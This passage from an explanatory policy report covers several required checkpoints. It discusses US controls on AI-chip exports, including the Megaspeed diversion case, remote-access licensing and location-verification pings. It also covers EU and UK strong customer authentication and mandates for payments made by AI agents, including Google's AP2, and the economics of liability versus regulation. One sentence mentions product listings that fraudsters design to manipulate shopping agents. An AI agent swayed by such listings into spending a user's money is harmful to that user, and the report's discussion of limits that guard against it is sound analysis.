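The steps have different legal foundations:

| Step | Who does it | Does the law require it as a step? |
|---|---|---|
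| Classification | Exporter | Yes, the licence and the filing depend on it |
| Licence | Government | Yes, for listed combinations of goods, destination, user and use |
| Laboratory test | Independent lab | Yes, for H200-class chips going to China under the 2026 policy |
| Comparing names with lists | Exporter, and often its bank and carrier | Generally no, but shipping to a listed party without a required licence is an offence |
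| Export filing | Exporter or its agent | Yes, with exemptions for some low-risk goods |
| Check before loading | Carrier | Yes |

The law forbids certain sales without a licence but leaves firms to work out how to avoid making them, so most list screening exists because firms want to avoid penalties. In principle this flexibility is efficient, since a firm that sells aircraft parts to three airlines doesn't need the same software as one that sells electronics to thousands of strangers.

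The quality of the checks varies a lot. A firm has to decide how closely a name must match. An exact search will miss a Chinese company whose name has several English spellings, but a looser one may flag so many innocent customers that staff dismiss the alerts. The firm also has to decide how far to trace a buyer's owners, which can mean searching company registers in several countries. Each further step costs money and may lose a sale, while the harm from a missed diversion falls mostly on the public, so a small reseller that expects no investigation has little reason to check thoroughly.

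Unlike brokers, who must review and certify their filters, exporters have no general duty to review and certify their list screening. Even Nvidia, which had a team assessing sales for warning signs, has recently rebuilt much of its system. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, describes a new chief compliance officer, a new head of global intelligence and a new board committee on export controls. Nvidia added all of these voluntarily, and until recently it could operate without them.

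Some export restrictions apply only if the exporter knows about a forbidden use or user. The regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so a firm can't protect itself by refusing to read its own files. But an investigator still has to prove what the firm knew, often years later. A licence requirement that depends only on the goods and the country doesn't need that proof, because the exporter must apply for a licence regardless of what it believes about the customer.

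### Megaspeed and the missing licence

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. The department had also described several cases in which US chips went to one company and then on to China. In such schemes, the first sale can pass every check at the American border because the paperwork lists a real buyer in a permitted country.

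The case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, shows in more detail how this might happen, although investigators have not yet established how many of its chips reached China or who knew. McGuire describes the sequence of events in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that draws on New York Times reporting. In the autumn of 2023, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. Three weeks later, a newly incorporated company in Singapore took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

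Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, which is tiny for a data-centre business. Yet it won a large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

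The missing check was therefore a government review of the sale. Nobody had to ask the bureau whether a company with almost no money should receive billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, so firms that stood to profit from the sale made the decision. There was no error for the filing or the carrier's check to reveal. If the documents named Megaspeed in Singapore as the recipient, they were accurate, even if incomplete.

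Nvidia eventually responded, reportedly putting Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. McGuire points out that US export controls don't forbid selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States, so suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence. The Entity List applies to every exporter, but Nvidia's list applied only to Nvidia, so it didn't stop a server company that already had Nvidia's chips from selling them to Megaspeed.

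At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, and maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

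That may be true, and it would matter a lot in an investigation of Nvidia, but it doesn't help much in judging the checkpoint, which can fail even if everyone running it is honest. Huang also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is a fair point, since a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a data centre after Nvidia sells it. McGuire is more critical and sees at least a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, as well as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies. The two views are compatible. If a manufacturer can't follow its chips through the supply chain, that is a reason to give some of the decisions to somebody else.

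Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire found Huang's answers evasive. Without that number and a count of the illegal shipments that screening has prevented, nobody can say what share of attempted smuggling the system stops. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the inquiry would continue and that the committee had authorized a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

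### Facts declared at one moment

Like Knight Capital's checks, export screening comes too early, since it examines a shipment at departure and diversion usually happens later. eCFR defines the ultimate consignee, the person abroad who finally receives the goods, "as known at the time of export", and defines the country of destination in much the same way. The filing form has a field for the recipient's type of business, and "Other/Unknown" is an acceptable answer. The filer may also rely on information from others if that reliance is reasonable.

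A smuggler can exploit this in several ways. The simplest is to lie about the end user, for example by naming a university that knows nothing about the order. A shell company is harder to detect because it exists and does place the order, and only its purpose or owners are hidden. The smuggler can also ship the chips legally to one country and then send them on to another.

The US also claims authority over that second journey, which its law calls a re-export. A chip that needs a licence to go from California to China also needs one to go from Singapore to China. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, re-exporters skip steps 27 to 29, starting with the electronic filing, so an airline in Singapore has no American confirmation number to look for. In computer security terms, the system lacks complete mediation, because the prohibition still applies after the chip leaves the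 US but most of the checks happen only at the American border.

Some transfers don't pass through a border checkpoint. The filing rules exclude electronic transmissions, so controlled software can leave over the internet without a filing, even if it needs a licence. A Chinese company that can't buy an AI chip may also be able to rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it from Beijing. The chip stays at the destination listed in the export documents, but the company still gets the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it.

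### A wider licence requirement

The government responded to some of these problems with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

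Under this rule, a supplier to a company like Megaspeed would have to apply for a licence even if it believed the company was Singaporean. The rule replaces a firm's private judgement with a government checkpoint. A Chinese-owned firm in the United States could still buy chips there without a licence, but it would need one to export them to Singapore. Honest buyers in five countries now have to wait for approval, and smugglers may move to a country that the rule doesn't cover. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, but will probably do so only after the smugglers have moved.

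The same rule covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. If the chips have already been delivered, the data centre needs a licence for the change of use before it starts serving such customers above the threshold. Separate data centres count together if they are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up a contract.

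Chip exporters and data centres must now check their customers thoroughly, including who owns them directly and indirectly. This makes part of the formerly voluntary screening a legal duty. The firms still do the checking, though, and officials far from a data centre in Malaysia may not notice if it checks poorly.

### Looking through company names

The affiliates rule targets shell companies more directly. A listed company can easily evade a list of names by setting up a subsidiary and ordering through it. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to any business in which they own a stake of at least half, which is why DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) calls it the 50% rule.

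The rule was in force for only a few weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it that November for one year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES connects the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. So in December 2026, if a buyer's parent is on the Entity List but the buyer is not, the parent's listing doesn't automatically extend to the buyer.

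Reviving the rule would close an easy bypass, but it would also rely more on exporters' own checks, the weakest part of the system. Exporters can download a list of names, but they have to investigate ownership, and a listed company could still avoid the rule by holding only 49% of a business or having a friend hold the shares. The chip controls already applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies when Megaspeed bought its chips, but on paper its new owner was in Singapore.

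### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification would add a check after delivery, when the present system detects very little. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to find out whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), possible methods include inspecting the site, having the company attest to the location, and having the chip respond to a signal.

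A ping can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay t. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = c·t/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance will be shorter. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without getting the secret key out of the chip.

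The industry disagrees, at least in public, about whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Nvidia's Huang statement mentions Fleet Intelligence, a tool the company has already deployed to help detect smuggling. Three security companies have written to Congress in support of the bill, but Sputnik notes that they develop location technology and would benefit from the bill.

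The details of the rule will matter at least as much as the technology. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the department could choose periodic audits instead of pings. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand, and argues for inspections at random or at very short notice. The objection seems right, since audits can be periodic without being unannounced.

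In early December 2026 the bill was still not law, but negotiators were considering including it and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Two days later McGuire judged that Congress would probably pass three measures strengthening export controls by the end of the year.

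Even a reliable location ping would reveal a diversion only after the chip had shipped, when the signal came from the wrong place or stopped, so it couldn't serve as a checkpoint for that shipment. It could serve as one for the next shipment if the bureau refused further licences to buyers who couldn't account for their earlier chips. Chips could also be designed not to run without a recent confirmation of their location, which would put a checkpoint before their use. That would be a much stronger control, but a fault in it could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

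## How do payment rules require authorization before money moves?

A card payment has to clear its checkpoint while the customer waits, whereas export screening can hold a shipment for days. People made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. About 17 million of those payments, or one in 6,500, were fraudulent.

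### From the shop to the bank and back

Suppose a customer pays €60 for a pair of shoes. The shop's terminal sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles the shop's card sales. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which uses the card number to find the issuer, the customer's bank. The issuer runs its checks and sends an approval or a refusal back along the same route.

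When the issuer approves a €60 purchase, it sets aside that amount in the customer's account. The shop gets the money after it submits the completed sale and the banks settle, typically a day or two later. The final amount can differ from the approved one. For example, a self-service petrol pump gets approval for a maximum amount before the driver starts filling the tank, then charges only for the fuel dispensed.

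Contracts set most of this procedure. Banks agree to a network's rules when they join it, and shops agree to them through their acquirers. The rules determine when a shop needs approval, what the messages contain and who bears the loss if a customer disputes a payment. A shop that completes a sale without the required approval risks a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the money back. If the issuer's computers are down, the network can often approve or decline the sale in its place, within limits the issuer set beforehand. This seems a good way to handle failure, since it lets small, ordinary purchases go ahead while stopping unusual ones.

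In Britain, initiating a payment requires the customer's explicit consent, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). British and EU law also require strong customer authentication (SCA) for many electronic payments and make banks refund most payments that the customer didn't authorize. Issuers would probably check payments even without these laws, but the use of SCA depends more on the law. The EBA (2025) notes that SCA is not legally required when the payee is outside the EEA, and that providers often don't use it for those payments.

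### What strong customer authentication adds

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) made strong customer authentication (SCA) compulsory in 2020. The payer must supply evidence from at least two of three categories: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The factors must be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other.

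Remote payments, such as online purchases, must also use dynamic linking, in which authentication produces a code that works only for the amount and payee the payer specified. If the customer orders the shoes online, the bank's app might show "€60 to the shoe shop" and ask for a fingerprint. If malicious software then changes the payee or raises the amount to €600, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers against relying on remembered approvals, and dynamic linking avoids this by tying each approval to a single payment.

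In 2024, providers applied SCA to 64% of card payments by value but only 40% by number, mainly because customers can tap a card for small purchases without entering a PIN. The technical standards under PSD2 allow several other exemptions. The table shows the main reasons for skipping SCA on remote card payments, with fraud as a share of the value paid in the second half of 2024.

| Reason for skipping SCA | When it applies | Fraud rate |
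|---|---|---|
| Low value | Payments up to €30, until too many have gone through since the last SCA | 0.11% |
| Trusted payee | The payer has used SCA to put the payee on a list | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | The same amount to the same payee, after SCA for the first payment | 0.13% |
| Secure corporate process | Businesses using payment systems as secure as SCA | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | Payments up to €500 that look low-risk, if the provider has little fraud | 0.08% |
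| Merchant-initiated payment | The payee starts the payment under a mandate that the payer approved with SCA | 0.12% |

(Merchant-initiated payments are strictly outside the SCA requirement, not exempt from it.)

The exemption for transaction risk analysis lets a provider skip strong customer authentication (SCA) on low-risk card payments if its fraud rate is low enough. The rate must be no higher than 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% for payments up to €250, and 0.01% for payments up to €500. A provider whose fraud rate stays too high loses the exemption. The rule therefore relaxes the checkpoint for firms that can show they need it less, which neither the market access rule nor the export rules do directly.

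Skipping strong customer authentication (SCA) also changes who bears the loss if a payment is unauthorized. If the issuer didn't require SCA, the customer pays nothing unless they took part in the fraud. If the shop or its acquirer failed to accept SCA, it must compensate the issuer. So a provider has a reason to use an exemption only where it expects the extra fraud to cost less than the sales it would lose by requiring SCA.

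Payment providers can also avoid strong customer authentication (SCA) by misclassifying payments. In 2024, they reported 26% of the remote card payments made without SCA as outside the scope of the requirement. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank consider this share high because, under earlier guidance, card payments that the payer initiates through the payee are within scope. They want further investigation. Regulators face a similar problem when exporters classify their own chips.

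### How much fraud does SCA prevent?

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money directly to another account, made up €2.5 billion of the 2024 total, and cards €1.3 billion. But cards had a higher fraud rate by value, at 0.033% compared with 0.001% for credit transfers.

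The EBA and ECB report that the fraud rate for card payments was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the EEA than for domestic payments, and they suggest that the absence of SCA requirements there may explain the gap. It probably explains some of it, but we can't treat the 17-fold difference as the size of SCA's effect.

The comparison is with domestic payments, not with all payments inside the EEA. Fraud is generally higher when a payment crosses a border, even between two EEA countries where the same SCA rules apply. The EBA and ECB suggest that weak cooperation between providers in different countries may be a reason. Location also matters when the authentication is the same, since card payments with SCA to payees outside the EEA still had much more fraud than other payments. Britain, which is outside the EEA, also requires SCA.

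The kind of purchase probably differs as well. The fraud rate for remote card payments was 13 times the rate for in-person payments. If Europeans mostly buy from distant countries online, as seems likely, fraud on those purchases would be high whatever the authentication rules. SCA may also have pushed some fraud outside the EEA, because thieves with stolen card details will look for shops that don't ask for it. That would widen the gap without reducing total fraud by the same amount.

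The gap was smaller among card payments within the EEA, where those without SCA had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SCA either, because providers decide which payments to exempt, partly by judging which are safe. Such exemptions can make SCA appear to increase fraud. Credit transfers had a higher fraud rate with SCA than without it, largely because the exempted transfers include companies' payments through secure systems and people's transfers between their own accounts.

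A before-and-after study, like the one Chakrabarty and colleagues did on market access, would be more informative, but full data for the EEA begin in 2022, two years after the requirement took effect. The available figures support the view that SCA reduces card fraud, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

### Avoiding the check, or getting the victim to pass it

According to the EBA, newer types of fraud often target exempted payments. The average fraud rate for remote card payments was 0.091%. Low-value, recurring and merchant-initiated payments had higher rates, but payments exempted through transaction risk analysis had a slightly lower rate, and payments to trusted payees had a much lower one. The EBA and ECB compare the exemptions with the 0.033% average for all card payments, which most of them exceed. The remote average is a fairer benchmark because the overall average includes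 purchases in shops, which are much safer.

Most of these rates changed little between 2022 and 2024, so they are stronger evidence that fraud is concentrated in some exempted payments than that it moved there. Credit transfers to payees on the payer's trusted list had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers as a whole. A victim who believes a fraudster's story can add the fraudster to the list.

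The evidence that fraud has shifted towards tricking the payer is stronger. Payments that criminals manipulated the payer into making rose from 65% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2023 to 74% in 2024. This implies an increase from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, which would account for most of the growth in payment fraud that year. SCA does little to stop such a payment because its release condition tests who is paying, but not whether the payee is a criminal. The real customer is using the real phone and intends to send the amount on the screen to the payee on the screen.

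Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud. One likely reason is that many providers treat any payment that passed strong customer authentication as authorized, and so refuse to refund it. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reject this view because a person can authenticate a payment without legally authorizing it.

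Lawmakers have responded by adding checks and making providers liable. Since October 2025, most euro-area providers have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer of a mismatch. This is a soft block, since the payer can still go ahead. Britain lets firms delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and need time to contact the customer, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026). It also makes the sending provider reimburse most consumers who fall for such scams, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving providers split the cost equally, according to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields.

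### When the payer is a program

Freshfields gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to book a holiday in Argentina below a set price and pay with whichever card earns the most rewards. The agent searches for offers, chooses one and completes the payment. Strong customer authentication (SCA) relies on a person to enter a PIN, touch a sensor or respond to a message on a phone, which the agent can't do in the usual way.

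The user could give the agent their password and let it read the codes sent to their phone. The payment might then go through, but anyone who took control of the agent would have both authentication factors. Alternatively, the agent could ask the user to confirm each payment. This works well enough for booking a holiday, but if the agent makes dozens of small purchases a week, the user loses much of the convenience and may start approving requests without reading them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that having a person check every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*.

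Dynamic linking creates a more basic difficulty because the code has to match a particular amount and payee, but the user often instructs the agent before either is known. Pinsent Masons, also a law firm, considers a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. That user hasn't specifically authorized any one purchase. If the agent buys something absurd for £90, it is unclear whether the payment was unauthorized and who should bear the loss.

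The existing exemptions from strong customer authentication (SCA) are of limited use to shopping agents. The exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount and payee each time. Merchant-initiated payments can vary in amount, but the payee starts them, and a shopping agent acts for the payer. A list of trusted payees would let an agent buy without SCA only from sellers the user has already approved.

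### A mandate with limits

A better arrangement would have the user authenticate once, when setting the limits, and have software check every later payment against them. Pinsent Masons thinks regulators may propose splitting authorization into these two stages. A simple mandate could set a maximum for each payment A, a total budget B, a list of permitted payees M and an expiry time T. The gatekeeper would release a payment of amount a to payee m at time t only if

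a ≤ A, S + a ≤ B, m ∈ M and t ≤ T

where S is the total of the payments it has already approved under the mandate. Suppose the user allows £40 per payment and £100 in total, at two named supermarkets, until the end of the month. After £70 of purchases, the gatekeeper would approve an order for £25 but refuse one for £35, even though £35 is below the limit for a single payment.

S has to include payments that the gatekeeper has approved but the banks haven't yet settled. Otherwise the agent could send ten requests for £40 at once, and each would seem to fit the budget. The SEC made brokers count orders as soon as customers entered them for the same reason. If the agent can use cards from two banks, the user has to divide the budget between them, as a broker can divide a credit limit among exchanges.

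The check should be outside the agent, like a broker's limits on a trading agent, so that a forged message can't reach it. Some payment companies are already building such controls. Freshfields describes card-network schemes that give the agent a single-purpose token instead of the card details and let the consumer set spending limits on it. Another option is a prepaid "AI wallet", which is a simple hard block because the agent can't spend more than the wallet contains.

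These limits don't stop a bad purchase that falls within them. Pinsent Masons mentions product listings that fraudsters design to manipulate agents, and an agent allowed to spend £100 anywhere could lose all of it to one of these. Limiting the agent to a short list of payees would prevent most such losses, but it would also stop the agent from finding a better price elsewhere. The issuer's fraud checks remain useful but need adjusting. A burst of payments in a few seconds normally suggests a stolen card, but an agent may produce one while doing what its user asked.

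### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, an open specification for payments made by AI agents. It records instructions and approvals in cryptographically signed digital documents called mandates. The signature lets other parties confirm who signed a mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

The procedure is simplest when the user is present. The user asks a shopping agent for running shoes, and the agent finds a pair. The merchant signs a cart listing the item and price, which commits the merchant to those terms. The user's device displays the cart, and the user approves it with a key stored on the device, which creates a cart mandate. Like a dynamically linked code, the mandate covers one price and one payee, so the agent can't use it to buy something else.

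A user who won't be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate in advance. It states in ordinary language what the agent understands the user to want, and it has an expiry time. It can also set a price limit, name the acceptable merchants or products, or require that the purchase be refundable. The agent may then buy a matching item without asking the user. A merchant who can't tell whether an item meets the description can require the user to confirm the purchase.

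In both cases a third document, the payment mandate, can go to the card network and the issuer along with the ordinary authorization request. It shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The issuer can then approve the payment, decline it or ask for further authentication. AP2 therefore adds information to the existing checkpoint without replacing it.

The signed documents should make disputes easier to resolve. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the mandates show what the user approved and what the merchant agreed to sell. But a valid signature doesn't prove that a purchase matches the instructions. Software can easily check a price limit or an expiry time, but deciding whether a pair counts as "comfortable shoes for a wedding" takes judgement, and the agent may judge badly. The payment mandate also doesn't have to contain all of the user's instructions, so the issuer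 may be unable to enforce them when the payment arrives.

AP2 is voluntary, so an agent that has the card details can bypass it by typing them into an ordinary checkout page without a mandate. To prevent this, a law or a network rule would have to make issuers refuse agent payments without a mandate, and issuers would need a reliable way to recognize an agent that didn't identify itself.

### Where the law stands

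In its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, Britain's FCA committed to considering whether regulation needs to change to support agent payments. Payment Expert considered this notable because the FCA had previously preferred to apply its existing rules to new technology.

The Treasury's consultation followed in July. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how payment regulation needs to adapt to AI agents, and whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. It acknowledges that the current regulations predate these agents and may not fully accommodate them.

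The consultation also covers the government's commitment to start revoking the SCA provisions in its payment regulations, so that the FCA can write rules focused on outcomes. The government accepts that SCA's technical standards have reduced fraud, but considers them too burdensome for customers. Outcome-focused rules could make it easier for the FCA to treat an advance mandate as adequate authentication, but firms might find it harder to know what the rules require, as American brokers did with the phrase "reasonably designed".

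The government also intends to create a new right for payment initiation firms, which start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. One option would let these firms lodge a mandate for a series of payments with the customer's bank. The proposal concerns recurring payments of varying amounts and doesn't mention agents, but it could suit payments made by agents. The bank would have the mandate before the first payment and could check each later one against it, without relying on the agent to stay within the limits.

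By October the FCA was planning a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarizes the guidance. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A regulated firm remains responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplies the AI, and a technology company may need its own authorization if its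 agents provide payment services.

The FCA has also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. The FCA plans a policy sprint with firms and technology providers to work on this further. For now, each firm decides whether to let agents pay, and existing rules on consent and authentication still apply when it does.

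The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Under the political agreement reached in November 2025, providers would have to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the provider. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading and that nothing was law yet. Until the regulation applies, PSD2's authentication rules still govern agent payments in the EU. Freshfields observes that these rules don't explicitly provide for authentication by anything other than a person.

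## When does a required checkpoint do better than a ban, a voluntary check or liability?

A checkpoint rule is worth having only if firms would run too few checks on their own and the required check does more good than the alternatives. Economists have mostly treated this as a choice between controlling a risky activity beforehand and making those who cause harm pay for it afterwards.

### Control beforehand or payment afterwards

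Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that bear on the choice between liability and regulation. Two favour regulation: the party causing the risk may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and its victims may never sue. The third is whether officials or the parties themselves know more about the risk. The fourth is administrative cost, which often favours liability because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

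Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument in mathematical form. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability r(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + r(x)·h

but a firm that faces only liability minimizes

x + r(x)·q·min(h, y)

where q is the probability that the victims sue and y is the value of the firm's assets. The two are the same only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full.

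Suppose an accident would do $10 million of harm, the firm has $1 million, and victims sue half the time. An accident then costs the firm $500,000 on average, a twentieth of the harm. A $20,000 safeguard that cuts the probability of an accident by one percentage point would save society $100,000 but the firm only $5,000, so the firm won't buy it. Courts can make up for a low chance of being sued by raising damages, but that doesn't help if the firm can't pay even the ordinary amount.

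Liability gives a buyer that couldn't pay damages very little reason to be careful. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had few assets when it started buying AI chips. If a company like that passed its chips to a foreign army, the people harmed would struggle to trace their losses to a data centre in Singapore, and the company couldn't compensate them anyway.

Regulation's weakness in Shavell's model is that the regulator can't see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets a single standard that suits the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little. So regulation does better than liability when firms have few assets or are rarely sued, or when they all pose similar risks.

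A checkpoint rule can avoid some of this, because the gatekeeper sees each action and can treat different actions differently. American brokers, for example, set a separate credit limit for each customer. But the gatekeeper also needs a reason to set its limits well, and liability can supply one. Shavell finds that combining a required standard with liability is often best. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, since the threat of damages leads the riskier firms to exceed it. Liability adds nothing if it is too weak to push any firm beyond the standard, and the standard is unnecessary if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

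This assumes that firms know their own risks. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms don't, and can correct for it when they underestimate the danger. Knight Capital seems to have made a similar mistake. It had a strong financial reason to prevent its accident but hadn't considered that its router might malfunction. A regulator that has investigated several such accidents can require a check that a firm would not have thought it needed.

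### Counting the costs of a checkpoint

Shavell's model treats care as a single quantity. For a checkpoint, we can count the actions it stops. Suppose people take N actions, of which a share p are harmful, and each harmful one causes a loss of L. The checkpoint covers a share c of all actions. It stops a share d of the harmful actions it sees (the detection rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (the false-stop rate). Each false stop costs k, and checking an action delays it at a cost of t. The net benefit is

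N[cdpL − c(1 − p)fk − ct]

The first term is the harm prevented, the second is the cost of false stops and the third is the cost of delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a million payments are harmful and each causes a loss of $50,000. A checkpoint covers 90% of all payments, stops 80% of the harmful payments it checks and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. Each false stop costs $20, and the delay costs 5 cents per payment checked. The checkpoint stops 72 harmful payments, which saves $3.6 million. It also stops about 9,000 harmless ones, which costs $180,000, and the delays cost $45,000. The net benefit is about $3.4 million.

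So the checkpoint makes 125 false stops for every true one, but it is still well worth having because a true stop saves 2,500 times what a false one costs. But the result depends heavily on k. If a false stop cost $400, perhaps because customers missed flights or lost business, the checkpoint would do slightly more harm than good.

The table compares this base case with two kinds of bypass and with a ban. It assumes that each harmless payment is worth $10 to the people making it. (A false stop costs more than that because somebody has to sort it out.)

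| Rule | Harmful payments stopped | Harm prevented | Cost to harmless payments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint covering 90% | 72 | $3.6 million | $0.2 million | $3.4 million |
| Checkpoint covering 30% | 24 | $1.2 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Checkpoint covering 30% of harmful payments and 90% of harmless ones | 24 | $1.2 million | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Ban that everybody obeys | 100 | $5.0 million | $10.0 million | −$5.0 million |

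In the formula, c multiplies every term, so a bypass shrinks the benefit but can't turn it into a loss. However, the formula leaves out the fixed cost of building the system. A checkpoint that cost $2 million would pay for itself at 90% coverage but not at 30%. The third row is more realistic than the second, since thieves have more reason than honest customers to look for a way around the check.

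The ban does worst here because it gives up $10 million of useful payments to prevent $5 million of harm. The ban would beat the checkpoint if a harmless payment were worth less than about $1.60.

The same formula applies to a voluntary check, but c then depends on how many people use it. American states ran something close to an experiment on this with opioid prescriptions.

### When doctors had to look

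Between 1999 and 2010, opioid prescriptions in the United States rose by 300%, and deaths from opioid poisoning more than quadrupled. States responded with prescription drug monitoring programs, databases that show which controlled drugs a patient has received and from whom. A doctor who looks up a new patient can spot "doctor shopping", collecting prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other.

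At first, most states let doctors use the prescription database but didn't require it, and few doctors used it. In the first year of Florida's program, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. Some states then required prescribers to check it before prescribing. When New York did this in 2013, daily queries rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. These laws require a check but leave the doctor, as gatekeeper, to decide whether to prescribe.

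Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, compared the two kinds of program. They used a 5% sample of patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, which gave them about 950,000 patients in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. During that time 17 states introduced a voluntary program and ten introduced a requirement to look. The model is

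Yₛₜ = δₛ + δₜ + β·POLICYₛₜ + εₛₜ

where Y is an outcome in state s and half-year t, δₛ absorbs lasting differences between states, and δₜ absorbs changes common to all of them. The coefficient β therefore compares the change in states that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in states that didn't.

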